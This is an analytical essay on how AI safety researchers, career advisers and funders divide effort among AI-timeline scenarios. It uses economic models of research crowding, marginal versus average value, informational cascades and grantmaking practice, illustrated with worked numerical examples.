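Ord gives several examples of what groundwork can achieve. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also used to think it was too late to write another book, since one takes about five years from planning to impact, but a 20% chance of being too late removes only 20% of the expected value. He adds that direct work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after adjusting for both factors.

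### Work that carries over

Greenblatt agrees that people should allow for a wide range of dates, but thinks most of them should still focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. Delaney similarly argues that people have time to change plans if AI turns out to be further away than expected, but can't recover the lost years if it turns out to be closer.

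How much this matters depends on what else the early work helps with. In the example with 90 people on early AI, suppose each year they spend also counts as 0.8 of a year of research for late AI. That raises the value of an extra year on early AI only from 0.0056 to about 0.0064, because late AI will get plenty of research anyway. An extra year on groundwork is still worth more, at 0.0100.

Suppose instead that each year on early AI counts as a tenth of a year of groundwork. The 90 researchers then contribute the equivalent of 18 years of groundwork, which nearly doubles total groundwork and cuts the value of an extra year of it to 0.0053. An extra year on early AI is now worth 0.0061, more than an extra year of groundwork. The order reverses at any fraction above about 7%.

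Such carry-over is plausible, since preparing for early AI also trains people. MacAskill and Taylor expect this work to build a research community that could move on to other problems, but they warn that delaying some work for late AI has drawbacks. Political candidates, for instance, need years to rise from junior offices to influential ones.

Technical results may carry over less well. Ord expects that by 2035 the core technology could be different, other companies could lead, and China could be ahead in chips. Preparing for early AI may even do harm if AI comes late, because people could stop listening to researchers whose warnings seem to have been wrong. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small. Nobody in this debate has measured how much work carries over, so it's hard to know whether the figure is above or below about 7%.

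### Same forecast, different jobs

Two people with the same forecast can still be right to prepare for different dates. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very early AI, and high-school students on later AI. An employee who could change a company's safety policy next month has a lot of leverage if AI comes early, while a student has almost none then but may have a great deal in 2040. Choosing dates by personal fit also spreads a community's effort over several of them, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

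Delaney tentatively suggests that the community focus on "30th percentile timelines", meaning AI that arrives around the date by which it has a 30% chance of arriving. He picks a date earlier than the median because he finds the arguments for focusing on early AI slightly stronger overall. But a newcomer can't use a single target date to decide where to work without knowing how many people are already aiming at it.

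### The missing headcount

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers are preparing for each timeline. The counts described earlier sort people by organisation and method, and Delaney only remarks that it could be interesting to analyse how the safety community divides its effort between timelines. The neglectedness argument for early AI therefore includes an estimate of how much work the world will have done by the time AI arrives, but no figure for how many of today's researchers are already preparing for early AI.

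People have conflicting impressions instead. In *Propose a debate topic* (2026), a forum thread from January, Ord wrote that effective altruists' hedge against early AI had become "more of a full-on bet". He was less certain by March, in *Broad Timelines*. He still advises governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early AI, and thinks AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against it. But he says only that they may be going further and betting on it, because it's hard to know everything they are working on. A reader of MacAskill and Taylor's note also had the impression that the community gives too little priority to medium and long timelines.

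A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* disagrees, and thinks that too much work goes into aligning AI relative to delaying it, and that much of the research on other problems assumes AI will come late. The commenter had seen almost no reports on how to solve those other problems if AI came early. Both impressions could be accurate, because many alignment researchers may be planning for early AI while few people working on other problems are.

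Scenarios in which AI comes late may also differ from one another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, asked other forum users whether neglectedness was a reason to act as if AI would come soon. One reply was that AI safety might be neglected both if AI comes very soon and if it comes very late. In the second case, progress might have stalled for years, and people might have stopped taking the danger seriously. The total amount of work would then stop growing, which would weaken the case for leaving late AI to future researchers.

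A commenter on Delaney's essay proposed a table with types of work as rows, AI arrival dates as columns and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. The table would also need the number of people in each cell, and its rows would have to separate groundwork from research that can wait. In the example, only ten people are doing groundwork for late AI, so a newcomer has a lot left to do. But even an empty cell for research on late AI would be little evidence that a newcomer is needed there, because 100 people will do that research later.

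## Why researchers who each pick the best problem can still crowd it

If somebody filled in that table, every researcher would know how many people were preparing for each scenario. They might still divide themselves badly, even if they all agreed on what matters and each chose sensibly, because a person can gain more from joining a group than the group gains from having them. Economists and computer scientists have modelled the consequences, mostly for companies seeking patents and academics seeking credit.

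### Two researchers and two problems

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) begins with two researchers who each choose between a high-value problem, H, and a low-value one, L. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability p. Two researchers on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. Each then expects half of the value, as in a patent race that both are equally likely to win.

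The paper states this in symbols, so these numbers are only an illustration. H is worth 1.6 and L is worth 1. One researcher succeeds with probability 0.5. With two working independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.75.

| Choice | What each researcher expects | Combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Both on H | 0.6 each | 1.2 |
| One on each | 0.8 on H, 0.5 on L | 1.3 |
| Both on L | 0.375 each | 0.75 |

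If a researcher's colleague works on H, the researcher gets 0.6 by also working on H and 0.5 by working on L. If the colleague works on L, H is an even better choice. Both therefore choose H, although they would achieve more in total by splitting up.

The second person on H raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which adds 0.4 to the total. But that person's own expected gain is 0.6, because 0.2 of it comes from the colleague, whose expected gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

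How much more valuable does H have to be for this to happen? Write z_H and z_L for the two values. Both researchers choose H if half its expected value beats working alone on L:

(q/2) × z_H > p × z_L, or z_H/z_L > 2p/q

Having both on H is best for the total only if the second person adds more there than on L:

(q − p) × z_H > p × z_L, or z_H/z_L > p/(q − p)

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.75, the thresholds are 4/3 and 2. The researchers rightly split up if H is worth less than 4/3 times as much as L, and rightly both choose H if it's worth more than twice as much. In between, both choose H even though one of them should be working on L.

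The range is wide only if the researchers would often duplicate each other's success. For independent attempts, the thresholds simplify to 2/(2 − p) and 1/(1 − p). If each researcher has a 90% chance of success, they wrongly crowd H when it's worth between 1.8 and 10 times as much as L. If each has a 1% chance, the range shrinks to between 1.005 and 1.010 times. Two people working on an AI scenario would hardly ever duplicate each other's success, so the effect matters there only for larger groups.

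Stronger patents wouldn't help, because they give people rights over solutions, and the crowding happens because nobody owns the problems. If someone owned each problem, the owner of H would pay a second researcher at most 0.4, the value that researcher would add. The owner of L would pay up to 0.5, so the researcher would go to L.

### From two researchers to hundreds

In a large pool, researchers who each go where their own share is biggest end up spread so that the average value per researcher is equal across scenarios, whereas total value is highest when marginal value is equal. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the two divisions coincide if returns follow a power curve, nᵃ, because average value is then always 1/a times marginal value. With square-root returns, for example, both divisions would put 414 of the 440 researchers on scenario A and 26 on scenario B.

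Under logarithmic returns, the average value per person overstates what a newcomer would add, especially in the larger group. If people joined whichever group had the higher average, about 374 would settle on A and 66 on B, while the best split is 352 to 88. With the 374 to 66 split, the average would be about 0.091 in both groups, but one more person would add 1.4 times as much in B as in A.

This leaves the combined total only about 0.2% below its maximum. Hopenhayn and Squintani find larger losses in a model of patent races, where the best allocation can produce up to about 20% more than the competitive one. Share-seeking also can't explain a split as uneven as the original 400 to 40. At that split, a researcher's share is larger in B (0.133) than in A (0.086), so share-seekers would move from A to B. If a real scenario were that overcrowded and returns were logarithmic, something else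 would have to be keeping people there.

More generally, too many people choose the more rewarding problems if adding 1% more researchers to a large group brings a smaller percentage gain than adding 1% more to a small one. That gain must eventually shrink as the group grows when the goal is to solve a single problem, because the chance of success can't go above 100%.

The problem that rewards a researcher most may not be the most important one. If two problems are equally valuable but one is easier, too many people work on the easier one. Hopenhayn and Squintani also cite a model by Kangooh Lee in which the more valuable problem can get too few researchers because it's harder. So in AI safety, too many people might work on the scenario with the most convenient experiments and too few on the one with the highest stakes.

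### Solving good problems too soon

In the cases so far, researchers chose a problem once and stayed with it. When they can move on to other problems, crowding has two further causes, which Hopenhayn and Squintani think could matter far more.

One reason is that a good problem keeps its value until someone solves it. In the paper's example, two researchers work for two periods. Problem H is worth 3 and problem L is worth 1. One researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. In the second period, both work on the best problem still open.

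| First-period choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on H | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| One on each | 1.5 | 1.05 | 2.55 |

The two choices are equally good over one period, but splitting up is better over two, because H is then more likely to still be open when both researchers can work on it together. However, neither researcher wants to start on L. Whoever did would expect 0.90 over the two periods, compared with 1.25 for staying on H, and the colleague would get half of the second-period benefit. In a group of hundreds, the person who moved would get almost none of that benefit.

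This argument assumes that there will be a second period, but an AI catastrophe might come first. Suppose H were worth 3.2, so that putting both researchers on it was slightly better in the first period. Splitting up would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a second period was above about 37%. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have less reason to hold back from the best problems.

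The other reason is that when somebody solves a problem, everyone else who was working on it has to retrain or re-equip to work on another. A researcher deciding whether to join considers how much time and money they would spend on switching problems, but not how much they may make the rest of the group spend by solving the problem first.

Hopenhayn and Squintani work out what happens if new problems keep arriving and each researcher loses an amount of value c by switching problems. If the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth z₀, a problem worth z attracts (z − z₀)/c people. Suppose z is 10, z₀ is 4 and c is 0.5. Then 12 people work on the problem, and when one of them solves it, all 12 switch and lose 0.5 each. Their total loss of 6 leaves a net value of 4, the same as the least valuable problem. Making switching easier doesn't help, because more people join. If c falls to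 0.1, the problem attracts 60 people, who again lose 6 in total.

Using patent values from an earlier study and a switching cost of 1 million, the paper calculates that competing researchers achieve about 28% of the best possible value, falling to about 17% as the switching cost approaches zero. These are rough estimates for an economy in which problems get solved and everyone moves on. People working on AI takeover don't expect to finish on a particular day and then all retrain at once, so the estimates fit specific technical questions better than whole scenarios. Retraining is difficult in academic science too. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) discusses the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and concludes that planned training matters.

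### Dividing the credit

Academics compete for recognition more than for patents. Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, model researchers who choose among projects of different importance and difficulty to get as much credit as possible. The natural rule gives each project credit in proportion to its importance and divides it equally among those who succeed. Kleinberg and Oren find that this rule generally produces a worse allocation of researchers across projects than they could achieve.

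*Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student report that builds on the model, notes that the best allocation is never worth more than twice as much as the one researchers settle on. It can be worth almost twice as much, though. Suppose ten researchers can each solve any problem for certain, and there is one problem worth slightly more than 10 and nine worth 1 each. All ten choose the big problem, because a tenth of its value is slightly more than 1. Together they achieve about 10, when they could have achieved about 19 by spreading out.

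Surprisingly, distorting the credit can repair the allocation. Kleinberg and Oren show that this works in two ways, and both are easy to see in the example where H is worth 1.6 and L is worth 1:

- Credit can be out of proportion to importance. If solving L earns 1.25 in credit, someone working on it alone expects 0.625, which beats 0.6 for sharing H. The researchers split up and achieve 1.3.
- Credit can be out of proportion to people's contributions. Suppose a famous researcher gets all the credit whenever both succeed. The less famous one then expects only 0.4 from H and chooses L.

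The second arrangement is unfair, but it gives the less famous researcher exactly what they would add to H. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) reports a similar result for people who divide their effort among several projects. Rewarding them roughly in proportion to their marginal contributions brings the total value they produce close to its maximum, and to almost 95% of it in what the paper calls natural cases.

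Researchers' dislike of being beaten to a result can help too. Carmon and colleagues add a penalty for this to the model and show that, for equally able researchers, the best allocation is then worth at most 1.5 times as much as the actual one. But a community can't count on its existing incentives to help. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that prizes and academic careers may draw too many people into competing for a few high-profile breakthroughs.

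### Who joins the race

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, look at a slightly different choice: whether to leave one's everyday research to join a race for one big problem. The first person to solve it gets a reward V. Each participant pays a fixed cost F to enter and gives up x of ordinary output per unit of ability per unit of time. (They call ability "scientific capital", which also includes money and equipment.) If d is the difficulty of the problem, h a participant's ability and S the combined ability of all participants, that participant expects

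(V − xd) × h/S − F

In their example, three experts on ancient languages are considering trying to decipher symbols from an Australian cave. Alice has an ability of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. V is 20, d is 5, x is 1 and F is 4.

| Who takes part | Alice expects | Bob expects | Carol expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 6.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Alice and Carol | 6.71 | – | 0.29 |
| Bob and Carol | – | 4.33 | 2.67 |
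| All three | 3.89 | −0.05 | −0.84 |

Two outcomes are stable: Alice and Bob take part, or Alice and Carol do. In either case the person left out would lose by joining. If only Bob and Carol took part, Alice would join, and Bob or Carol would then do better to leave. Bergstrom and colleagues consider Alice and Bob the more plausible pair, because Bob loses more than Carol by wrongly staying out and less by wrongly joining.

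Whether two is the right number depends on how much society gains from an earlier solution. Alice alone would take 0.5 units of time on average. Bob's help cuts that to 0.33, and adding Carol would cut it to 0.26. If society bears the same costs as the scientists and doesn't discount the future, Bob's help justifies his entry cost only if getting the answer one unit of time sooner is worth at least 24, and Carol's only if it's worth at least 57. So Bob should have stayed with his other work if the value is below 24, and Carol should have joined if it's above 57.

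A prestigious problem can therefore have too few or too many researchers. AI safety might easily be above the upper threshold, since the benefit of preventing a catastrophe could be enormous compared with the credit anyone would get for it.

### People who care about outcomes

Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe and don't mind who gets the credit may still crowd a problem, depending on how they estimate their impact.

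Many people would naturally estimate their own impact by estimating what everyone on a scenario will achieve together and taking an equal share. Carmon and colleagues show that, if researchers are equally able, this share equals each one's expected credit under the equal-split rule. If you are one of the two researchers on H, there is a 25% chance that only you succeed and get the full 1.6, and a 25% chance that you both succeed and get 0.8 each. Your expected credit is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, or half of the combined 1.2. An altruist who uses this method makes the same choice as a colleague who wants credit.

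Here are three ways of counting your own impact when a colleague is already on H:

| What you count | On H | On L | You choose H if it's worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full value whenever you succeed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 × L |
| An equal share of the expected total | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.33 × L |
| The difference you make | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 × L |

Only the person who counts the difference they make goes to L. Equal shares still suit some purposes. Carmon and colleagues point out that the equal-split rule is a case of the Shapley value, a standard way to divide what a group has produced together. But the next person can't use a fair division of past achievements to work out where they would add most.

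Researchers crowd even more when each counts the full value of a solution, because they then ignore what others are working on. Carmon and colleagues consider a rule that gives full credit to everyone who solves a problem. Suppose 50 researchers are each certain to solve whichever of 50 problems they choose, and one problem is worth slightly more than the others. They all choose that one, and nobody solves the other 49. Someone who picks a scenario by importance alone reasons in much the same way.

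Researchers who compete for credit may therefore crowd less than those who simply work on whatever looks best. Philip Kitcher made a related argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). According to the forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, he thought that scientists who cared only about truth would all work on the theory with the most evidence behind it, while credit-seekers would more often take up neglected but plausible theories, because pioneers get more recognition. Later work by philosophers includes a 2003 paper by Michael Strevens (abstract on PhilArchive), which proposes an explanation for the priority rule, the practice of rewarding whoever makes a discovery first at the expense of everyone else working towards it.

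So an altruist who stops caring about credit, and therefore about how many others are working on the same problem, could make the crowding worse. To avoid this, they have to choose a problem by estimating the marginal value of their work on it, rather than their share of the credit.

If researchers each choose the scenario where they would add the most, they can reach the best split without anyone directing them, provided they choose one at a time, headcounts are accurate and returns diminish. They can't rely on this if they all choose at once. If 300 newcomers saw on the same day that A had 400 people and B had 40, and all joined B, it would have 340 people, and one more researcher would add 3.4 times as much in A as in B. Marginal reasoning can also leave a scenario neglected when returns increase at first. Scenario C, for example, suits a team of 20, but nobody choosing individually would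 want to start work on it.

### When concentration does no harm

This crowding is harmful because people duplicate work or spend effort switching problems. If they did neither, it could be best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem and then move on together. Suppose H and L each take 100 researcher-years, and ten people can share either job without waste. If all ten start on H, they finish it after 10 years and L after 20. If five people work on each, both take 20 years. Starting together on H finishes the more valuable problem ten years sooner without delaying L.

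Hopenhayn and Squintani accept this exception. In their model of switching costs, the misallocation disappears if moving is free, because competing researchers then do what a planner would want. AI safety doesn't fit the exception very well, because a large team on one scenario will duplicate some work, and an expert on deceptive models can't quickly become an economist. The exception fits better within a scenario, where researchers with similar skills can work through a list of experiments one after another.

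Even clear evidence that a scenario is overcrowded wouldn't show that the field as a whole has too many people. Hopenhayn and Squintani hold the number of researchers fixed and ask only how they divide themselves among problems. They cite evidence that society gains about twice as much from innovation as the innovators do, which suggests that companies invest too little in research overall, even while too many of them chase the same ideas. The same could be true of AI safety. In the example with 400 people on A and 40 on B, moving to the best split adds about 0.4 to a total of 39.9. Doubling both groups adds 5, even though A stays just as overcrowded relative to B.

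## Why career and grant decisions leave the correction out

People can also crowd into a scenario because they never estimate what one more person would add, or because they estimate something else by mistake. In the AI safety career estimate mentioned earlier, for example, the author divided the field's chance of success by its headcount.

The author estimated that the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would end up with harmful goals by default and safety work might help. A commenter who objected to the estimate used a figure of 1,000 people for the size of the field. If that figure is right, each person's equal share of the credit is 100 chances in a million.

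Under logarithmic returns counted from the first researcher, the next person adds 10%/(1,000 × ln 1,000), or about 14 in a million. The average per person is therefore 6.9 times too high. That factor depends on how much the earliest people achieved, but it can be estimated without knowing this by considering what the field could do with half as many people. If half the field would have a fraction h of the full field's chance of success, the average is too high by a factor of ln 2/(1 − h).

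| Chance of success with 500 people (10% with 1,000) | Average is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 9% | 6.9 |
| 8% | 3.5 |
| 7% | 2.3 |
| 6% | 1.7 |

The commenter assumed that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 5–10%, and so expected the corrected value to be only a bit smaller than the original. That assumption would make the next person worth 72 to 144 in a million. But the commenter also thought that half the field would have much more than half the chance of success, and both views can be true only if the full field's chance is well above 10%. The author accepted the objection and added a correction to the spreadsheet.

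Another EA Forum post estimates both the marginal and the average value of a person in the field. In one of its models, which has logarithmic returns and a field of 350 people, one more person would lower the probability of catastrophe by 49 in a million. A second model divides a reduction of 10 percentage points unequally among the same 350 people, for an average of 286 in a million each. The total reduction is about the same in both models. The second figure is nearly six times as large because it is the average across everyone already in the field, while the first is the effect of adding one more person.

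Neither slip much affected the argument it appeared in. Both posts were about whether AI safety work is worth doing at all, and their estimates were so large that a factor of six or seven hardly matters. The choice between scenarios is more sensitive to an error that size, since scenario B led scenario A by a factor of only 2.5. But these estimates don't help with that choice, because they treat AI safety as a single field with a single headcount. A more recent estimate by a student does the same. The student took the idea of counting in doublings from the commenter's objection.

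### What a newcomer can look up

Readers can find plenty about how important a scenario is, but they have to estimate how many people work on it. A review of published material on hiring in AI safety, compiled in April 2026, found no reliable current figure even for the whole field, and listed that figure among the information that people ought to publish. The review sorts jobs by role, such as research, policy and operations, so it doesn't show which scenarios need people.

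Leaving out the number of researchers on each scenario because it is hard to find amounts to assuming that the number is the same for every scenario, even if it seems cautious. A rough guess would be better. Someone who thinks scenario A is four times as important as scenario B, and that A has 5 to 20 times as many researchers, can already tell that B is the better choice under logarithmic returns.

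There is good evidence that headcounts are scarce, but little evidence of how this affects people's choices. Newcomers may get a fair idea of which areas are crowded from conferences and conversations, or they may have the figures and ignore them.

### Training places and jobs

A newcomer who has worked out that B is the better choice still needs someone to train or employ them. Suppose each scenario has one training place a year for every ten people already working on it, so A has 40 places and B has 4. Even if every newcomer prefers B, 40 of the 44 end up on A. Both groups grow by 10%, so A is still ten times as large the following year. As long as there are enough applicants to fill every place, their preferences don't affect the split.

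Places are scarce. According to the April review, many research fellowships, the usual way into the field, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations also struggle to find senior researchers who can mentor junior ones, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. Training doesn't always match demand. For example, employers want people with information security skills, but very few programmes prepare such people for AI safety.

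The model isn't quite right, because several fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they don't find enough applicants they consider good enough. No one has counted places by scenario either. The figure of one place for every ten researchers is invented, and a new programme could offer more places on B than B's size would suggest.

Where research fellows go next could soon matter more than where researchers work now. The April review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 FTEs that McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. If even a quarter of them stayed, the field would grow by about half in one year.

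### Advice for everyone at once

A career guide gives all its readers the same advice. In the example, "join B" is good advice for the first 60 newcomers and bad advice for most who come later, but the guide's author doesn't know which of them is reading. "A is the most important scenario" remains true however many people act on it, so an author who wants a guide to stay accurate for years has a reason to write about importance and say little about the value of adding one more person.

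Headcounts in published advice also go out of date. An older profile of AI risk puts the number of people working on it at about 300. Under logarithmic returns, a reader who relied on that figure when the field had 1,100 people would overestimate the value of one more person by a factor of almost four.

Advice about the next person is also easy to misunderstand. In one forum exchange, a researcher complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing to work on at the margin, alignment researchers heard him saying that nobody should work on it. Someone replied that the two claims were pretty similar, since he had written that additional researchers should not go into it. The two claims do lead a newcomer to the same choice, but they are very different for people already doing the work, because most of A's researchers should stay even when the next person should go to B.

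A writer who expects this reaction may prefer not to mention crowding, especially if colleagues work on the crowded scenario. This is a guess about motives, and one exchange is weak evidence for it.

### How a sensible crowd can follow two people

Newcomers also look at what respected colleagues have chosen, which is reasonable because those colleagues may know something. But if everyone does this, many people can end up making the same choice based on very little evidence.

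Suppose scenarios A and B are initially equally likely to be the better choice. Each newcomer has some private evidence, such as an impression from reading the main papers, which points to the right scenario 70% of the time. Newcomers choose one after another. They can see what earlier people chose, but not why, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first person's evidence favours A, so they join A.
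2. The second person can tell what the first person's evidence was. If their own evidence also favours A, they join A. If it favours B, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin. Suppose they join A.
3. The third person's evidence favours B. But they have seen two people choose A, which has a 59.5% chance of happening if A is better and a 19.5% chance if B is better. That favours A by about 3 to 1, while their own evidence favours B by only 7 to 3. On balance, A has a 57% chance of being the better choice, so they join A.
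4. The fourth person sees three people on A. However, the third would have joined A whatever their own evidence was, so their choice reveals nothing. The fourth person is in the same position as the third and also joins A.

Everyone after that does the same. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade, in which it's best for each person to copy those before them, regardless of their own evidence. Nobody in the example makes a mistake or cares about fitting in.

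Cascades start quickly. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 0.04%. By the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the crowd ends up on the wrong scenario about 25% of the time. One person relying only on their own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of several hundred is hardly more reliable than one of its members. If 11 people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 8% of the time.

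*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has private evidence. That evidence favours B for 99 of them, but the one person whose evidence favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's evidence for B cancels out the first person's evidence for A, so the second person also chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. All 100 end up in A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

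If the second person had followed their own evidence, the third would have had two pieces of evidence for B and one for A, and everyone after that would have gone to B. By copying, the second person hides their own evidence from everyone who comes later. Banerjee calls this a herd externality. He shows that everyone in a large enough group could expect to benefit from agreeing in advance to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices.

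A respected first mover makes things worse. If the first person's evidence is right 75% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the first person's choice gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of that option. Those odds outweigh the 7 to 3 odds from one person's contrary evidence. A second person whose evidence points the other way therefore copies the first instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after them does the same.

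Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. In the example with two early choices of A, suppose someone publishes an argument for B that is as reliable as one newcomer's private evidence. The next person whose own evidence favours B will then choose B. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions can change abruptly.

### Do cascades happen in AI safety?

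Banerjee includes academics who choose "hot" topics among his everyday examples, but he doesn't measure how often they do so. Nobody seems to have measured it in AI safety either. The models assume that people see only each other's choices, but AI safety researchers also publish long arguments for their choices. If newcomers read those arguments and judge them for themselves, they get much of the evidence too. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that a crowd that can see everyone's evidence eventually corrects its mistakes.

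Researchers also choose between working on a scenario and not working on it, and can't easily put 57% of a career into one and 43% into another. This matters because critics of such models showed that herds can disappear when people choose how much to invest instead of all or nothing. The amount each person invests then reveals how confident they are. (Others later found that herds come back if people can also choose when to invest.)

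The more important difference is that people in these models lose nothing by joining a crowd. The tenth diner at a restaurant enjoys the meal as much as the first, but a researcher who joins a crowded scenario adds less than earlier ones did. Anyone who takes this into account will eventually leave the cascade.

For example, suppose A and B are equally important and have 20 researchers each, but only one of them is tractable, and nobody knows which. Returns are logarithmic, and private evidence is again right 70% of the time. The first two newcomers have evidence for A and join it. If the second newcomer's evidence had favoured B, they would have joined B without needing to flip a coin, because B was slightly less crowded. The two choices therefore reveal two pieces of evidence for A, and a third newcomer with evidence for B still thinks A has a 70% chance of being the tractable one.

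Newcomers then join A regardless of their own evidence until it has 47 people. At that point, for someone with evidence for B, joining A is worth 0.7/47 = 0.0149 and joining B is worth 0.3/20 = 0.0150, so that person joins B. From then on, people's choices reveal their evidence again. Without dividing by headcount, A would keep growing indefinitely. The division spreads people out and also helps later newcomers learn what earlier ones thought.

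### How funders choose

A funder can compare many projects at once, so correcting for crowding should be easier for a funder than for a newcomer. But the way funders find and judge projects can still make that correction harder.

AI safety funders give much of their money to people who apply. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Applicants first sent 300 words, and the funder invited the strong ones to write a full proposal. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invites proposals from anywhere in the world, with grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in the other. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited expressions of interest from individuals and organisations worldwide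 until January 2026.

Most applications are likely to come from researchers working on scenarios that already have many people. If A's 400 researchers and B's 40 are equally likely to apply, and their proposals are equally good, a funder that picks the best proposals will give about 91% of its grants to A. The money then follows the existing split, much as training places do. To correct for crowding, the funder would have to accept weaker proposals on B. With the marginal values from the example, a proposal on B is worth funding ahead of one on A if it would get at least 40% as much done per person.

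Funders also go looking for projects. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, describes in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* what trainees would do on that funder's technical team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Besides processing incoming proposals, trainees might assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects the funder could start itself, or try to interest potential grantees in important neglected work. By seeking out neglected work, the funder is trying to correct for crowding. But the page doesn't break down the $150 million, so it's unclear how much went to projects the funder sought out and how much to applications.

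### Judging projects one at a time

Even a funder that knows the headcounts can overestimate the value of its grants if it judges each proposal separately. If it considers 40 one-person proposals on B, each appears to add 0.0361, for a total of 1.44. But funding all 40 doubles the headcount and adds only 1. The funder has overestimated the total by 44% because it assessed each proposal without counting the other 39. To avoid this, it has to update the headcount after each grant or decide in advance how much each area should get.

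Coefficient Giving makes some decisions about whole areas. Its 2025 technical call named 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others. According to its updated *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, it decided in February 2026 to wind down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the projects already submitted than it had announced. This shows that the funder can reconsider an area as well as individual projects, but the update gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that crowding played a part.

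However, the 21 areas in the technical call are mostly research methods and questions, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave. Both of the call's motivations concern AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, one with systems at around human level and the other with systems far beyond it. Choosing well among the areas could therefore improve the mix of work on takeover without changing how much money goes to takeover rather than to, say, gradual disempowerment.

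That comparison may happen elsewhere. A technical team works within a budget that someone else sets, and Coefficient Giving has a separate programme for AI governance. Whoever divides the money between teams could be correcting for crowding, but none of these calls explains how they decide or gives the number of people already working in each area.

### Few evaluators

Open Philanthropy worked with technical advisers to draw up the research directions listed in its technical call. It describes the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and says it isn't meant to contain the objectively most important directions.

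If evaluators mostly come from areas with many researchers, such a bias will favour crowded areas. The page from MATS contains a hint of this. Max Nadeau, a program officer on the technical team, used to research robustness and interpretability, and 12 of the call's 21 areas come under the related subjects of adversarial machine learning or model transparency. But a funder that already thought these areas promising would hire people who know them, so the match doesn't show whether the funder's interest or the staff's backgrounds came first.

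One former grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Jake Mendel, another program officer on the technical team, has written that when the team isn't doing something people wish it would, the reason is often that nobody has had time to think about it much. An unfamiliar scenario takes longer to assess than a familiar one, so a shortage of time probably hurts the less crowded scenarios more. The team does try to widen its knowledge. According to MATS, its staff usually review the literature and ask many outsiders for their views for a new call.

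### What another funder would have paid for

A grant may also achieve less than it seems to because someone else would have paid for the project. Suppose a project on A is worth 10 and a second funder would certainly have supported it. If the first funder pays for it instead, the second funder can spend its money on its next choice, which is worth 6, so the grant adds 6 rather than 10. A project on B worth 8 that nobody else would fund would have been a better use of the first funder's money, even though the project on A looked more valuable.

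This mistake is more likely when many funders favor a scenario. Open Philanthropy's call lists several other sources of money for AI safety research, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, so its staff knew about other funders. But the list is meant to help applicants, and the call doesn't mention giving less weight to projects that other funders would cover.

The problem may be fairly small for Coefficient Giving. The April hiring review estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so many of its grantees would have had no other funder. A small donor has more reason to worry, because the largest funder might have covered the same project. Funders can also make the opposite mistake, when two of them each leave a project to the other and nobody pays for it. Without records of which rejected projects found money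 elsewhere, outsiders can't tell which mistake is more common.

### Has anyone shown that the correction is missing?

All of this explains how people could leave the correction out. It's harder to show that they do, or that the field's effort is badly divided as a result.

Headcounts alone aren't enough to tell whether an important scenario has too many people working on it. Even the best split in the example has four people on A for every one on B. If A were ten times as important as B, the actual split of 400 to 40 would be exactly right, and with square-root returns A would have too few people.

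The documented slips don't settle the matter either, because they show only that some people have publicly confused average with marginal value, not that anyone chose the wrong scenario as a result. In the first case, a reader pointed out the error, the author accepted it, and a later estimate used the reader's approach. This suggests that the community already knows about diminishing returns.

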